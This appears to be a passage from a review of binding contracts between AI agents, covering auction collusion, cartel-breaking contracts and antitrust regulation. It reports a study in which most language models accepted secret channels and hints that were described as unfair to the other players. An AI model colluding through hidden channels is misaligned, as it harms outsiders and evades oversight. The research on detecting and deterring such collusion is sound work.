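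Hiding the contracts until their order is final would remove much of the producer's advantage. But a commitment has no effect unless the other party can read it, so the contract has to be visible to that party and hidden from the producer. Sun and colleagues add that privacy technology affects speed and hardware requirements and limits what contracts can express.

Fake identities are another problem. Sun and colleagues doubt that identity checks can solve it, because a software agent can pose as many parties more easily than a person can. The cheap fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries support this concern. An agent could also flood the network so that other agents' commitments arrive too late.

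The choice between cryptographic proof and monitoring depends on how much is at stake. If cost rises with running time, Sun and colleagues' 2023 estimate implies that proving a 1-cent model run would cost 10 to 20 cents, which is cheap protection for a $100 job. Monitoring costs less per run, but if it has an even chance of detecting a $20 million theft, deterring that theft would take a deposit of more than $40 million.

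Later work has answered only some of these concerns. Sun and colleagues asked for tests of whether AI agents can coordinate through real commitment devices. The contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues had perfect enforcement and no profit-seeking block producer. Hua and colleagues' live test of monitoring had no real opponents. *Conditional Recall* (2025) still lists self-interested mediators and code that changes after inspection among the challenges for commitment devices.

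### Agreements that harm outsiders

A contract can benefit everyone who signs it and still harm others. The payment contract that makes two agents exchange files would enforce a price agreement between two shops just as well, and the shops' extra profit would come from their customers.

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes buyers who collude against a seller. Suppose a seller has two identical items and three buyers each want one, valuing it at $60, $80 and $100 respectively. Each winner pays its own bid. Normally the two who value it most win by bidding just over $60, so the seller gets about $120.

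Now the $100 buyer publishes a contract that bids 2 cents if both others commit to bidding 1 cent, and otherwise bids as usual. If they agree, the $100 buyer gets one item almost for free, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second. The $80 buyer's expected gain rises from $20 to $40 and the $60 buyer's from nothing to $30, so both agree, and the seller gets 3 cents in total.

The attack fails if the buyers' values are too far apart. If the lowest value were $30 instead of $60, the $80 buyer could gain $50 in the ordinary auction, so it would refuse. The analysis assumes that buyers know each other's values and can read each other's contracts. The seller can limit its losses by committing first to a minimum price. A minimum of $50 per item would bring it at least $100.

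The attack can also work in larger auctions when some bidders know nothing about it. A person who bids the usual amount would still win but pay the full price, while winning contract users would pay almost nothing. Chan and colleagues worry more broadly that cooperation between agents may harm people outside the group, including those less able to use such tools. They also suggest uses that could benefit outsiders, such as AI developers agreeing not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same.

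Requiring the agents involved to consent does not protect outsiders. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve language models a secret message channel or secret hints in four-player games. The offer described these tools as unfair to the other players, and each tool worked only if a chosen partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused this offer but often accepted when it was worded neutrally. The tools were not binding contracts, so the experiment shows that models are willing to collude but not that they can keep a collusive agreement.

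### How to break up a binding cartel

Cartels often fail because each member can profit by secretly breaking the agreement. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows how contracts can exploit this weakness, remove it and then restore it. Suppose a client pays two cloud companies $10 each to do the same calculation and compares their answers. The work costs each company $6, and each puts up a $20 deposit.

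1. In the Prisoner's contract, a company that gives a wrong answer loses its deposit to an honest one. If both agree to submit the same made-up answer, each makes $10. But if one secretly does the work, it makes up to $24, because it earns $4 on the job and receives the other's $20. The plan to cheat therefore falls apart.
2. In the Colluder's contract, the companies secretly put up a second deposit, which either loses if it gives an honest answer. If this deposit is more than $14, betrayal no longer pays and the cartel holds.
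3. In the Traitor's contract, the client forgives and rewards one company that submits the false answer but reports the plan. The reporter has kept to the secret agreement, so it also keeps its second deposit. Each company now expects the other to report it, so neither has reason to propose cheating.

The approach assumes that the companies care only about money, and it needs a trusted third party to investigate reports and conflicting answers. Each contract cost less than $1 to run on Ethereum in 2017. The approach would be harder to use against a price cartel, because customers have no deposit from the sellers to confiscate.

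### Visible contracts and refusing enforcement

Requiring parties to publish their contracts would help the authorities find price agreements. US law treats written price agreements more strictly than tacit collusion, in which sellers merely respond to each other's prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains that tacit collusion does not by itself violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, partly because courts struggle to distinguish it from independent decisions. In the theoretical model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), algorithms that respond quickly to each other inevitably produce some collusion.

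A contract that fines a seller for undercutting would leave clearer evidence of collusion. In 2015, US prosecutors brought their first antitrust case against an e-commerce executive, David Topkins. According to *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), he and other poster sellers on Amazon had explicitly agreed to use a particular pricing algorithm.

However, a disclosure rule would not expose a secret contract like the Colluder's, and a public contract may not reveal who controls the addresses. Visibility also helps colluders. According to an article described in the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), blockchain collusion is a more serious problem than pricing algorithms, because smart contracts could automatically record and punish sales below the agreed price. For ordinary sales, someone would still have to report the prices to the blockchain.

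A court or platform can also refuse to enforce harmful agreements. This works if the contract needs the court or platform to carry it out, but a smart contract that nobody can change will keep fining members whatever a court decides. Chan and colleagues leave open when agreements between agents should be legally enforceable.

Authorities can still punish the principals, and platforms can restrict the agents, for example by limiting whom they trade with, as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests. But a binding deposit makes a cartel more expensive to leave. If a shop earns $20,000 from a price agreement and would lose a $50,000 deposit by leaving, the expected penalty for staying has to exceed $70,000 to make leaving worthwhile. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $140,000.
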